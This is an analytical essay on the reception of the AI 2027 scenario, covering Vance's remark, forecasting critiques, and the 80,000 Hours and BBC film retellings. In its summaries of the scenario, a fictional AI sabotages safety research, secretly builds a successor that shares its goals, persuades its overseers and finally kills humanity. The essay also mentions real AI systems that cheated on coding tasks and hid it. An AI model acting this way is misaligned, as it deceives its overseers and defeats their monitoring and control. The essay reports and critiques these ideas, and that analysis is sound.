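Gyges's wider claim, about how people in general received the scenario, needs evidence from more readers than Vance. The evidence from the first weeks is mixed. Someone who knew only Roose's article might well have remembered a story about Chinese espionage, and an arms race was the danger that had become most vivid to Alexander. But Douthat doesn't mention China in his newsletter. He describes a choice between superintelligence that people have tamed and superintelligence that has escaped their control, and says that anyone who has seen the *Terminator* films can guess what happens in the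 second case. China was clearly a large part of what people took from AI 2027, but the idea that it displaced the danger from AI itself doesn't fit the coverage very well.

The authors reply that they were predicting a race and never recommending one. They say so in a footnote to the scenario and add that they hope what they depict does not happen. Kokotajlo has also said that the government in AI 2027 is incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and that the team was working on a new branch in which the government acts competently.

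He made the distinction on Douthat's podcast too, telling listeners that the scenario was "a forecast, but it's not a recommendation", and that events of this kind would be quite bad for humanity. He had just explained why countries would race. He asked Douthat to suppose that America and China both have superintelligence, but America keeps its own locked up while China puts its own to work in factories and weapons laboratories. After a year or so, he said, China would have the best products and fleets of drones that the American air force couldn't resist, and it might have found a way to stop American nuclear missiles.

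This settles the intent behind AI 2027, but Gyges was complaining about its effect. Kokotajlo's example of the country that stops alone is very close to Vance's fear, and much better worked out. A reader who misses the warning that follows it is left with a strong argument against pausing, and on the website that warning was in a footnote. But the race ending is also a kind of warning, and a reader who finishes it can hardly mistake it for advice.

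### From a remark to a credential

Admirers of the scenario began citing Vance's remark almost at once. Zvi put it under the heading "Write That Essay" and observed that you would be surprised who might read it. He quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who called it another win for the essay as a form and argued that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, so it might as well be from you. Zvi also mentioned that Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay about the approach of superintelligence. At this stage the remark was fairly good evidence that essays can reach powerful people, since a small nonprofit had written something long and strange, and within seven weeks the Vice President said that he had read it.

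By the summer of 2026, journalists were introducing the AI Futures Project by mentioning that Vance had read AI 2027. In July, Axios's *First look* (2026) reported on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 and said that AI 2027, the group's first essay, had drawn attention from AI researchers and the media and "was read by Vice President JD Vance".

The claim that Vance read AI 2027 is better supported than "read by millions", since it rests on his own word. It may still mislead people because it appears in an article about slowing AI down by agreement with China. A reader could easily suppose that reading AI 2027 had made Vance sympathetic to the idea, when all he had said about it was that he didn't know what would happen if China refused. Axios also described the Trump administration as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety, but did not credit AI 2027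 with the change.

Good evidence that the scenario influenced Vance's later views would be another mention of it, or at least an idea he was unlikely to have got elsewhere. If he described an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals until it is strong enough to stop pretending, that would be a fairly good sign. Comments about China or lost jobs would not be, because so many other people talk about them.

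Of the topics in the Rome interview, the Church was the one that continued to come up. In May 2026 Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about AI. Before it came out, Vance told reporters at the White House that he was looking forward to reading it, according to The Dialog's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026). Afterwards he told NBC News that what he had read sounded "very profound", as Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* reported. That June, *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cited the line about moral leadership from the Douthat interview.

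None of this can be traced to AI 2027, and neither can any policy. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (21 June 2026) said it wasn't clear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine he wasn't surprised by the lack of a plan, because no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce.

Vance returned to *Interesting Times* the same month. In *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, Douthat asked him about a peace deal with Iran, his new book about returning to Christianity, and his disagreements with the Pope over the war. Neither brought up AI.

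## What specialist readers took the scenario to claim

Vance mentioned AI 2027 in one sentence, but people who study AI or forecasting wrote many thousands of words about it that spring and summer. Several had also read the research supplements on the website. They disagreed about what kind of work it was. Some treated it as a forecast and checked it event by event, while others saw a shaky model with a short story attached.

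### A list of events to check

Kokotajlo and colleagues summarised the early responses on their blog. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, mostly liked the scenario but had eight qualms. He doubted that a single American company would lead the field, or that China would clearly fall behind. He thought companies would release models as strong as Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house. He also expected the public to remain indifferent to very advanced AI, and he found the authors too keen on humanoid robots.

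Harms treated AI 2027 as a forecast, since most of his eight points were about things that will either happen or not. Only one, that things might take slightly longer, was about the date. The authors answered several of his points but hardly needed to answer that one, and didn't, because their own medians were already later than 2027. On the single leading company, they replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that a lead of a few months would become a large gap once AI was speeding up its own development.

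The team explicitly discussed the difference between mode and median in its reply to another writer, Yitzi, who had published an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen and said its median was later than its mode partly because of such shocks. It published this explanation on its blog within weeks of the launch, but the website still had only the footnote.

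Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, worried that tariffs could add 15–17% or more to the cost of an advanced AI data centre. The authors accepted the figure but replied that the computation behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, about six weeks of growth makes up for a 17% rise in cost. They allowed for a delay of a few months.

Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which would surely notice that the safety team had caught it, lets people lock its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it earlier without changing the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out. He added that Agent-4 persuades people successfully in the race ending, so Wei Dai might take his question as a reason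 to doubt the slowdown ending. The team wrote the race ending first, which is consistent with that reading.

### A century of research in a year

In *AI 2027 Is A Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, software entrepreneur Steve Newman responded to the supplement on how fast AI would improve after the superhuman coder. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, when only part of a job gets faster, the slow part soon takes up most of the time.

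The authors had estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help in research, and about one year with it. Newman objected that this would require almost every part of the work to speed up enormously. If 95% of the work went 250 times faster, the figure in the authors' summary of his argument, and 5% stayed at the human pace, the fast part would take less than five months but the slow part would still take five years. Newman expected at least one bottleneck of this kind.

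The authors endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. He asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than people do. The copies could do all the different tasks in mathematics, so no slow human part would remain. The scenario likewise defines its superhuman AI researcher as better than the best people at every part of the job. Greenblatt thought computing power was the serious worry, because AI research needs experiments and faster thinking doesn't supply more chips. It would then matter how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same experiments. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company is ten times better at this than the median one, and he was willing to extend the pattern well beyond the human range.

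Newman and Greenblatt at least agreed on what AI 2027 claimed. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, read it the same way but objected on political grounds. He argued that AI progress tends to slow itself as AI becomes more important, because start-ups turn into cautious corporate suppliers, serving customers uses up chips that could have trained the next model, and society pushes back.

Leicht correctly guessed the authors' reply, which was that most of the important development in the scenario happens behind closed doors, before these forces have much effect. He countered that investors and governments are gambling on AI and will want to see successful products before they put in much more. The authors thought private demonstrations would keep the money coming for the year or so that the intelligence explosion lasts, and they cited Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion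 that had never made a product. That is a fair answer about the explosion itself, but the same forces could also delay its start, and a year of funding from patient investors wouldn't prevent that.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed critique came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that name. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examined only the supplement on when the superhuman coder would arrive. titotal described the forecast more accurately than most newspapers did, explaining near the beginning that 2027 was nobody's median and that the authors argued only that it was plausible.

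The simpler of the two models in the supplement starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on programming and research tasks, then sees which tasks AI can do. An 80% time horizon of an hour means an AI succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a person an hour. The model sets this horizon at 15 minutes in 2025 and estimates when it will be long enough for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland put the threshold at ten years, because METR's tasks are easier than real work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at about six weeks.

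The forecasters then assumed that the horizon's first doubling would take 4.5 months. In one version, every later doubling takes just as long, and in another, each takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave each of these versions a probability of roughly 40%.

In the shrinking version, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and their sum never exceeds 45 months, no matter how many there are. After *t* months the horizon is 15 minutes multiplied by (1 − *t*/45) to the power −6.58, which becomes infinite at *t* = 45. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

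The table works out the consequences for each threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out the model's later adjustments.

| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Doublings needed from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
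| Any length at all | No limit | No limit | Under 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is eighty times higher than Jurkovic's, but it adds only eight months in the last column. The starting point matters just as little. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, though the median moved to 2035. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, and said it was only meant to start from AI at about the present level.

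titotal accepted that a formula can be a decent approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks, but wanted a reason to choose this one. The authors' main reason was that the step from week-long to year-long tasks might need fewer new skills than the step from an hour to a week. titotal doubted it. A beginner with tutorials might get through a week's programming job, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience. And the data couldn't settle the matter, because METR had only eleven points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well, and by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

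The model also adds a speed-up for AI's help with research, even in the version labelled "exponential", so that version accelerates too. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3–30%.

The authors preferred their second, more complicated model, which begins by predicting when AI will match the best human score on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past scores. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by judgement instead of the result of this fit. titotal at first called this a falsehood in the write-up, then withdrew the word and apologised because a table in the supplement did list those dates, but still thought the presentation misled people.

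The graph on the website probably mattered more to the public than any of this. It shows past AI systems on a curve that shoots upwards. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it online, and Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. The graph didn't come from either model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the figure in the model was 10%. Lifland told titotal that he had meant the graph to give only a rough sense of the forecast. He then compared it with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it didn't represent them.

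titotal had no objection to people writing science fiction or building rough models. The complaint was about "stapling them to hypothetical short stories" and presenting the result on podcasts as rigorous research, which some people had then used to make decisions about their lives.

### Whether to print a warning

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, promised to correct the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that theirs was the "least bad" model anyone had published. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a chance of 25–40% by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, then edited the comment to say that it plausibly might. (The team's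 forecasts did later change.)

The discussion underneath was mostly about presentation. One reader had always taken the forecast as the intuition of clever people with a good record, and felt that its marketing had suggested something more objective. Another thought the role of intuition was obvious from AI 2027 as a whole, and that the supplement was meant to check the authors' views against known trends, not to generate them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a post on the same forum, welcomed the substance of titotal's work but objected to the word "bad" in its title, and argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

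Lifland defended the website's front page, which calls the scenario a best guess. He conceded that the supplement did not prominently explain how much depended on numbers chosen by judgement. But he hesitated to add a warning, because it might "update non-rationalists too much toward thinking it's useless". By non-rationalists he meant people outside the online community where such forecasts are common. He wondered whether his hesitation was motivated reasoning.

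His worry is understandable, since readers often take "we estimated this" to mean "we made this up". But by June most people who had heard of AI 2027 were presumably non-rationalists, and they most needed to know that two forecasters had picked the important numbers. Regular readers of that forum could work this out themselves or rely on titotal to do it.

### The normal technology essay

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) soon became the best-known alternative to AI 2027. The two Princeton computer scientists published it on 15 April, less than two weeks after AI 2027, but they had timed it for a symposium and weren't replying to the scenario. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They argue that a technology's benefits and harms come when people put it to use, which takes time however quickly laboratories improve it.

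People treated the two works as opposites anyway. The AI Futures Project team wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they had ended up as the side that thinks AI will be fast, against a side that thinks it will be slow. They thought this was a little too simple but close to the truth. They expected AI to start improving itself within "the next 2 - 10 years", a wider range than someone would guess from the title *AI 2027* alone.

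The two sides disagreed even about how widely AI was already being used. To show how fast AI spreads, the AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures might be right if the questions differed enough.

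Narayanan and Kapoor took AI 2027 to be a coherent worldview, with its own assumptions and its own idea of what counts as evidence. Its authors kept asking them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. The authors then asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw the pair's lack of a scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that writing such scenarios makes sense only for people who already hold the other worldview. They also felt that Alexander, to whom they attributed the AI Futures Project's response, mostly talked past them. He thought the dispute depended on whether AI could improve itself, while they thought that even a self-improving AI would still face obstacles outside the laboratory.

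Readers also simplified *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Interest in it surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people. Readers seemed to think the essay had predicted that AI would stop improving, which it had not, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the reaction strange. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, describes the pair as rejecting a rapid leap to superintelligence but not necessarily superintelligence itself. In their newsletter, however, they make the much stronger claim that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

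In July 2025 members of both camps met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised when they failed to find any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint article, which the two teams revised until they could all sign it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The article lists eleven points of agreement, including that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that AI must not control critical systems.

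The fourth point would have surprised many people who knew the scenario only from the news. All the authors expected that strong AGI, AI able to do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The AI 2027 team agreed to the 2029 date "only barely", and said that AGI in 2027 remained plausible but was earlier than their median forecasts. According to a note, Larsen's median, which most coverage had left out, was 2031 at publication, the same as Lifland's. The two camps still differed enormously about what would follow, since Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

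### Less patient readers, and smaller audiences

Programmers discussed AI 2027 in a long thread on an open web forum, though most of them argued about whether current AI tools write decent code. The comments described here are only those about the forecast or its authors, not a random sample of the thread. One programmer compared the scenario to seeing cars become more efficient and expecting one that needs no fuel. Another accepted that such an outcome was possible, but couldn't see why the authors were so confident that it would happen within two or three years. When someone pointed to Kokotajlo's successful forecast from 2021, a sceptic answered that a long article full of safe claims and hedges will always look right afterwards. None of these commenters mentioned a median or the slowdown ending, and they argued about 2027 as though it was simply the authors' prediction.

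Prospect magazine's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (June 2025), an article about the normal technology essay, also described AI 2027 as a scenario that "predicts" AI agents will outperform humans at virtually every task within two years.

The critiques appear to have reached far fewer people than the scenario. titotal's post had a score of 286 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which reflects votes, not readers. Even at a hundred readers per point, fewer than 29,000 people would have read it there, while almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. titotal also posted the critique elsewhere, so the true number may be higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, got much more press coverage. By September 2025 they could list three *New York Times* opinion pieces in a single month that discussed it in depth, along with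 articles in the *Economist* and the *New Yorker*. But the essay is more than 15,000 words long, so many people presumably know it, like AI 2027, from someone else's summary.

titotal had originally meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. The blogger gave up on that plan because the scenario kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views.

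## The 80,000 Hours film and other YouTube retellings

titotal's critique appeared in June 2025, so the YouTube video that provoked it can't have been the best-documented retelling of AI 2027, which came out a few weeks later, on 9 July. In *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), the presenter Aric Floyd goes through the whole scenario in a little over half an hour. It was the first long film on AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit whose podcast later interviewed Kokotajlo.

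Chana Messinger, who heads the team that made the 80,000 Hours film, described its costs and audience in unusual detail in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), a post of 24 December. Her numbers can be used to estimate how much of AI 2027 a mass audience watched.

### Nine weeks and $160,000

The team wrote the script in three or four weeks, filmed for three days and edited for another four and a half weeks. It spent about $50,000 directly and used some 450 hours of staff time. Messinger estimates the total cost at about $160,000. That works out to roughly $240 per staff hour, which presumably covers more than salaries. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

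By the time of the retrospective, the film had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time. (Messinger's table gives the date as December 2024, evidently a mistake, since the film didn't exist yet.) Each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents, or less than four cents excluding staff time.

*New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026), a post of 10 March, announced that the film had recently passed 10 million views. The latest figure comes from *Reading Guide & Coverage Overview*, a web page of copied YouTube statistics that listed 10.8 million on 9 June 2026. The page is a weak source, but its figure fits the earlier ones. If it is right, the film was still gaining around 60,000 views a week nearly a year after its release.

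People almost certainly spent more time watching the film than reading the original. The AI 2027 website had about ten million page views in 2025. If each had lasted two minutes and 45 seconds, the length of the average visit that October, the total would be about 460,000 hours, a third of the film's total. Visitors in April may well have stayed longer than those in October, but they would have had to stay much longer to close the gap.

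### How many viewers reached the endings

Dividing the hours watched by the views gives an average of about 9.4 minutes per view, consistent with Messinger's figure of 29% of the film. The two endings start about twenty minutes in, roughly 60% of the way through, so the average view stopped long before them.

The average view covered about 29% of the film, but that doesn't determine how many people finished it. At most, about 29% of views, or 2.6 million, ran to the end, and that would require everyone else to have left in the first second. Most people who abandon a film watch some of it first. If those who gave up had watched 15% of it, about five minutes, then about 16% of views, or 1.4 million, ran to the end, since 16% of views at full length and 84% at 15% average just under 29%. The estimate rises to about 1.9 million if those who gave up had watched 10%, and falls to about one million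 if they had watched 20%.

A reasonable guess for 2025 is one to two million complete viewings, though this counts some people twice and includes others who skipped ahead. Even if we generously assume that 100,000 of the website's first million visitors finished an ending, the low guess is ten times that number. Far more people have probably heard the two endings from Floyd than have read either of them.

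The people behind the other seven million or so views also came away with some idea of AI 2027, which depended on the order in which Floyd tells the story. He reveals the extinction in the opening couple of minutes, as a spoiler. An average view ends around the point where the plot reaches early 2027 and Agent-2. The slowdown ending comes much later, and Floyd's own doubts and those of other experts follow it, about three quarters of the way through. By the same reasoning as before, at most four views in ten could have reached the doubts, and the real share was probably much lower.

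### What Floyd says about the dates

80,000 Hours later played the film's whole soundtrack at the start of its podcast episode with Kokotajlo. In the film, Floyd introduces the scenario as a "month by month prediction" by a man known for being "very early and very right". To show that the world listened, he plays the clip of Vance mentioning the paper. He adds that the scenario "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless "we make different choices".

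He never explains that 2027 was only the authors' most likely year, and he doesn't give Kokotajlo's median of 2028 or Lifland's of 2031. He keeps the original dates, with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and Agent-4 by September, so a viewer has no reason to think that the authors expected things to take longer.

The film does convey another kind of uncertainty. Kokotajlo explains on camera that the future is a branching structure of possible outcomes. He says the team wrote "one and a half" of these, starting with the race ending, for which it asked at each step what was most plausible. This is a better account of how the two endings relate than most newspapers gave. Floyd later says events are very unlikely to follow the scenario exactly, and tells viewers that it "is not prophecy, but its plausibility should give us pause".

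But he treats the uncertainty as being about how events will unfold. In his closing remarks, he says that crazy things may happen on the way and some of the scenario will turn out false, "but that's where we're headed and we have less time than you might think". Someone who finished the film would know that the details were guesses, but not that the date was also a guess, or that the authors' median estimates were already later when they published the scenario.

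Near the end, Floyd plays clips of several people who disagree with parts of the scenario, including one who guesses that the date will be "more like 2031". In that context, the remark sounds like an objection to AI 2027, but 2031 was also the median forecast of two of its five authors.

### A gentler extinction

The film also changes how people die. In the original race ending, Consensus-1 kills everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons and drones. Floyd tells viewers that "there's no sudden apocalypse". In his version, Consensus-1 builds factories and gathers resources, reshaping the world to suit itself, and humanity "eventually" goes extinct because people are in the way. He compares this to people killing chimpanzees to build Kinshasa, and says this indifference is one of the things that affected him most.

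Floyd's version and AI 2027 give much the same motive for the extinction, but they describe the killing differently, and Floyd doesn't say what year it happens. Unlike most retellings, his is less lurid than its source, and leaving out the year at least spared his audience the common mistake of thinking that humanity dies in 2027. But a viewer who later read the scenario might be surprised to find a massacre in it.

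Floyd is suspicious of the slowdown ending, although it seems happy. Kokotajlo describes it as humanity muddling through, getting lucky and ending up with "some sort of oligarchy". Floyd then describes the cures and the end of poverty, but in his conclusions he returns to the ten people on the committee who still control the AI. He finds it one of the scariest things about the scenario that so few people hold so much power even when everything goes well. Roose had left out both endings, and Douthat's listeners heard about concentrated power mostly from Kokotajlo, so most people may have come across the idea through Floyd.

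### Whether the experts agree

After the clips of critics, Floyd says none of the experts questions "whether we're headed for a wild future". He says they disagree only about whether today's kindergartners will finish college before it arrives.

This is roughly true of the people in the clips he has just played, although one of them expects it all to take "at least a decade and probably much more" and complains of hearing for 12 or 15 years that AGI was around the corner. But the film-makers chose those people. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the film insinuates that most experts accept the scenario's main assumptions, and cited two surveys as evidence against this. In one, from 2025, 76% of AI experts thought that existing approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to scale up to AGI. In the other, from late 2023, AI researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years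 later than the scenario's, depending on how AGI was defined.

The second survey was already old when the film came out, and researchers have tended to predict earlier dates since ChatGPT. Still, a child in kindergarten in 2025 will finish college in about 2042. Twenty years after 2027 is 2047, so even the earliest of those medians falls outside the range of disagreement Floyd offers.

The first survey bears more directly on the film, because Floyd claims in his first takeaway that it is starting to look as though there is "no grand discovery, no fundamental challenge that needs to be solved" before AGI. Plenty of researchers would dispute that, and AI 2027 depends on a slightly different claim. In the interview that follows the soundtrack, Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez that the companies will first automate AI research and that the AIs will then achieve "all of those wonderful paradigm shifts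 that people are talking about". He is talking about superintelligence and Floyd about AGI, so both statements can be true. But viewers of the film probably wouldn't guess that Kokotajlo, its main interviewee, expects any paradigm shifts.

The same critic said any discussion of AI 2027 should start with three caveats: its conclusions rest on its authors' intuitions, its timeline model produces much the same result whatever data goes in, and the METR measurements behind the model have serious problems. The first matters most for viewers, since the film doesn't discuss the model or METR, and the critic asked whether people who finished the film would know that the conclusions rest on intuition.

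### Why its makers think it worked

Messinger offers more than a dozen explanations for the film's success. One is that a story makes people want to know what happens next. Others are that Floyd, a former actor, is charming on camera, and that Phoebe Brooks, who directed and edited, comes from film-making. The cinematic look was partly luck, since the team had been aiming for something closer to an ordinary explainer. Some viewers found the result so polished that they guessed Floyd was AI-generated.

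She says it was crucial that the team kept changing the title and the thumbnail (the small picture people click on) after release. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each film, most of them after launch, and YouTube shows different ones to different viewers. The results settle after about six hours, and the team then tries variations on the winner. Large lettering and, surprisingly, graphs do well. These tests favour whatever attracts viewers, accurate or not, but this film's title was harmless because it doesn't mention a year.

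80,000 Hours also promoted the film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. The newsletter was more careful than the film's opening. It told subscribers that the scenario explored "a possible future" and was worth taking seriously even if they didn't accept all its claims.

The newsletter can't have supplied much of the audience directly. Only 4% of the film's traffic, or about 356,000 views, came from outside YouTube, and that includes links in group chats and on social media. The newsletter may have mattered more at the start, when YouTube had little other data for deciding whom to show the film to. But Messinger noticed that people became more likely to click over time, which suggests that the strangers YouTube showed the film to were more interested than the subscribers.

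The channel's second film, *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One*, is about the episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler. It had largely the same team as the first film and about the same budget.

| | AI 2027 film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
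| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The first film's extra three months online explain little of the gap, because it drew more views than the second film on most days after the second launched. Hank Green, a very popular YouTuber, told his followers to watch the Grok film twice, but Messinger could see no clear effect on its views.

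The two films were made with about the same skill and money, so the threefold difference in views probably came from the subject and the novelty of a new channel. But the Grok film got more than fifty times the 50,000 views that the team had hoped for at best from its first film, so the craft must have helped too. It is hard to conclude more from only two films.

### A story or an argument

Matt Reardon criticised the AI 2027 film for not making an argument, and thought the Grok film did better. The AI 2027 film's makers explained at the launch that they chose a story because it could hold the attention of people who had never heard of them, whereas a film on why AI might threaten human existence would need viewers who already trusted them. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that viewers need more trust to accept a specific set of predictions than an abstract argument whose assumptions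 are stated openly.

The commenter has a point, though a story can hold someone's attention without convincing them. Reardon's criticism also applies more to some parts of the film than others. Floyd does argue that AI systems might deceive people. He explains that companies train them on how they behave, which can reward the appearance of good behaviour, and he mentions real systems that cheated on coding tasks and then learned to hide it. But he gives hardly any argument for the date beyond rising trends and Kokotajlo's record.

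Messinger and Floyd later moved closer to Reardon's view. They wrote that their first two films had been "circling around the central message", and that they wanted to go through at least one whole argument for worrying about a loss of control. Their third film, released in March 2026, is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The film also adapts a fictional scenario, but this time it presents the argument alongside the story. It had passed a million views by May, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026).

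Ordinary viewers mostly liked the AI 2027 film. Of those who rated it on YouTube, 97.3% liked it and about 10,000 disliked it. The complaints among its 35,000 comments were that it was speculative or alarmist, relied too much on people's claims about chatbots, and set America against China. Floyd had tried to prevent the last complaint by saying that the race wasn't about any one country being evil.

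Other critics worried about what viewers would do after watching. One followed the film's links to the 80,000 Hours job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at companies trying to build AGI. 80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't advertise jobs at those companies that advance what AI can do, only ones it thinks can help with safety. It is still awkward to warn people about a race and then direct some of them to the companies in it. Another viewer came away with dread and no idea how to help.

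Messinger admits that the team wants viewers to do something but isn't sure what. It has no good data on who they are or whether the film changed their behaviour. She thinks an hour of watching could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. By that estimate, 1.4 million hours of viewing would be worth anywhere from under 5,000 to 470,000 hours of reading.

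### Other channels

Other YouTubers also had success with videos about AI 2027. According to Messinger, Mithuna Yoganathan's *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future* was 8.1 times as successful as her average video. Messinger cites it and a BBC film as signs that the subject attracts viewers whoever presents it. Messinger chose these successes as examples, so they can't show how often videos about the scenario failed.

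AI Explained, a channel whose host goes by Philip, covered the scenario soon after it came out. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* praises his summary and lists his objections. He thought the authors underestimated both China's chances of catching up and the public anger that AI hackers would cause. He also expected a longer delay between AI passing coding tests and coding well. This last objection resembles the one that had persuaded Kokotajlo to move his median to 2028.

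## The BBC film and the popular press in summer 2025

On 1 August, three weeks after the 80,000 Hours film, BBC World Service released *AI2027* (2025), a YouTube film that tells the same story in eight minutes and eight seconds, about a quarter of the time. The BBC also published the story as an article in Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of West Africans speak, under the title *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?* The film's total viewership is unclear.

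### The plot in five minutes

The BBC illustrated the plot with AI-generated scenes. Picture captions in the Pidgin article credit Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, and Hailuo, a tool from the Chinese company MiniMax. By chance or as a joke, the BBC used Hailuo to picture an engineer at OpenBrain, the scenario's American company, and an American tool to picture the headquarters of DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

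The narrator opens by describing a world in which people barely have to work, then says AI 2027 also predicts the end of humanity. The plot takes up roughly the next five minutes. The critic Gary Marcus appears next, and the slowdown ending comes up only in the last 75 seconds.

Many of the film's details match the original scenario. The narrator says, for example, that OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. But the narrator also says Agent-3 can do all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the original, OpenBrain does claim to have AGI, but its best researchers are still useful in June 2027 because Agent-3 lacks their judgement about which experiments to try.

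The film makes a more important change where the story should split. Its safety team catches Agent-4 secretly building a successor that shares its goals. The evidence in the original is much weaker. OpenBrain's monitors notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as though it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other signs come from the unreliable lie detectors that Kokotajlo had described to Patel, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "there's no smoking gun".

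In the original scenario, the people who keep Agent-4 running are gambling on ambiguous evidence, with a rival two months behind. In the film, they know what Agent-4 is doing and keep it running anyway, which makes them look simply foolish. The film loses one of the scenario's better arguments, that a company might have to decide whether to stop before anyone can prove something is wrong. The narrator also leaves out the leak to the *New York Times* and the committee's vote, so viewers don't learn at this point that the story could have gone another way.

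### Gary Marcus and Thomas Larsen

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and writer, told the BBC that the scenario was "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". He liked its vividness because it makes people think, and he hoped it would lead them to ask whether governments were doing the right things about regulation and treaties. In the Pidgin article, he added that AI raises more serious problems than extinction, such as its effect on people's jobs.

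The narrator then reports a harsher objection from unnamed critics, who say AI 2027 doesn't explain how the AI agents make such huge leaps in intelligence. As stated, this is wrong, because AI 2027 describes several methods, including iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first uses a great deal of computing power to get better answers from a model, by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping only the best results. It then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly and with less computing power. The new model is smarter than the old one, so OpenBrain can repeat the process starting from a better model.

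This method had already worked for Go, where a program can easily tell who has won. The scenario also depends on it working for tasks whose results are a matter of judgement, which would require AI models to become good enough judges. A critic could reasonably doubt that this will happen by 2027 and find the explanation unconvincing, as titotal had found the timeline models, but the scenario does give an explanation.

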